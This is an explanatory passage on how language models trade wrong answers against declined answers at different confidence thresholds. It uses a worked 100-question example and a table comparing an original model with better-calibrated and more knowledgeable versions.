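With L = 9 and d = 0, the threshold is 90%. But if someone has just swallowed a cleaning product and can't reach a doctor, replying "I don't know" also does harm. If d = 3, the threshold falls to 60%. If the model can give the number of a poison helpline instead, d is close to zero again.

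The direction of an error can matter as much as its probability. If a model overstates a lift's load limit, people may be hurt, whereas understating it only inconveniences them. A single threshold for "engineering questions" would not account for this difference.

A general chatbot often can't tell whether a question about a fatal dose of paracetamol comes from a nurse, a novelist or a worried parent. A company that builds a tool for hospital pharmacists knows more about its users and could instruct the model to answer only above a set level of confidence. The open-rubric results suggest that this would make the model more cautious, but that it would still answer too often at the strict thresholds a hospital needs. The company would have to measure how often the answers are right at each threshold rather than rely on the instruction.

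### Which costs remain

Suppose a model is given 100 questions. Its confidence in its answers is 95% for 40 of them, 60% for 30 and 20% for the other 30, and these estimates are accurate. The table shows how many answers would be right and wrong at three confidence thresholds, for this model and two improved versions. The first has the same knowledge but can separate right from wrong among the 30 answers at 60% confidence. The second has learned more, which raises its confidence from 20% to 95% on 20 of the questions.

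| Model | Answers everything | Answers above 50% | Answers above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 right, 38 wrong | 56 right, 14 wrong | 38 right, 2 wrong |
| Better at judging its answers | 62 right, 38 wrong | 56 right, 2 wrong | 56 right, 2 wrong |
| More knowledge | 77 right, 23 wrong | 75 right, 15 wrong | 57 right, 3 wrong |

When the original model goes from answering everything to answering only above the 90% threshold, it makes 36 fewer errors but also loses 24 right answers, and no choice of threshold avoids this trade-off. The model with better confidence estimates loses only six right answers for the same reduction in errors, although it can't answer any more questions correctly than the original. If its estimates separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, it would lose none.

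Separating right answers from wrong ones more sharply helps achieve this. Better calibration in the narrow sense wouldn't, because the original model's percentages are already accurate.

More knowledge raises the number of right answers at every threshold, but the cautious version still loses 20 of them. A search that finds the missing fact has much the same effect, but Xie and colleagues found that it doesn't necessarily make a model better at declining to answer.

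A more detailed answer risks containing more errors unless every added claim is certain to be correct. The risk is smaller for a model with more knowledge, and marking doubtful claims lets the reader decide which to rely on.
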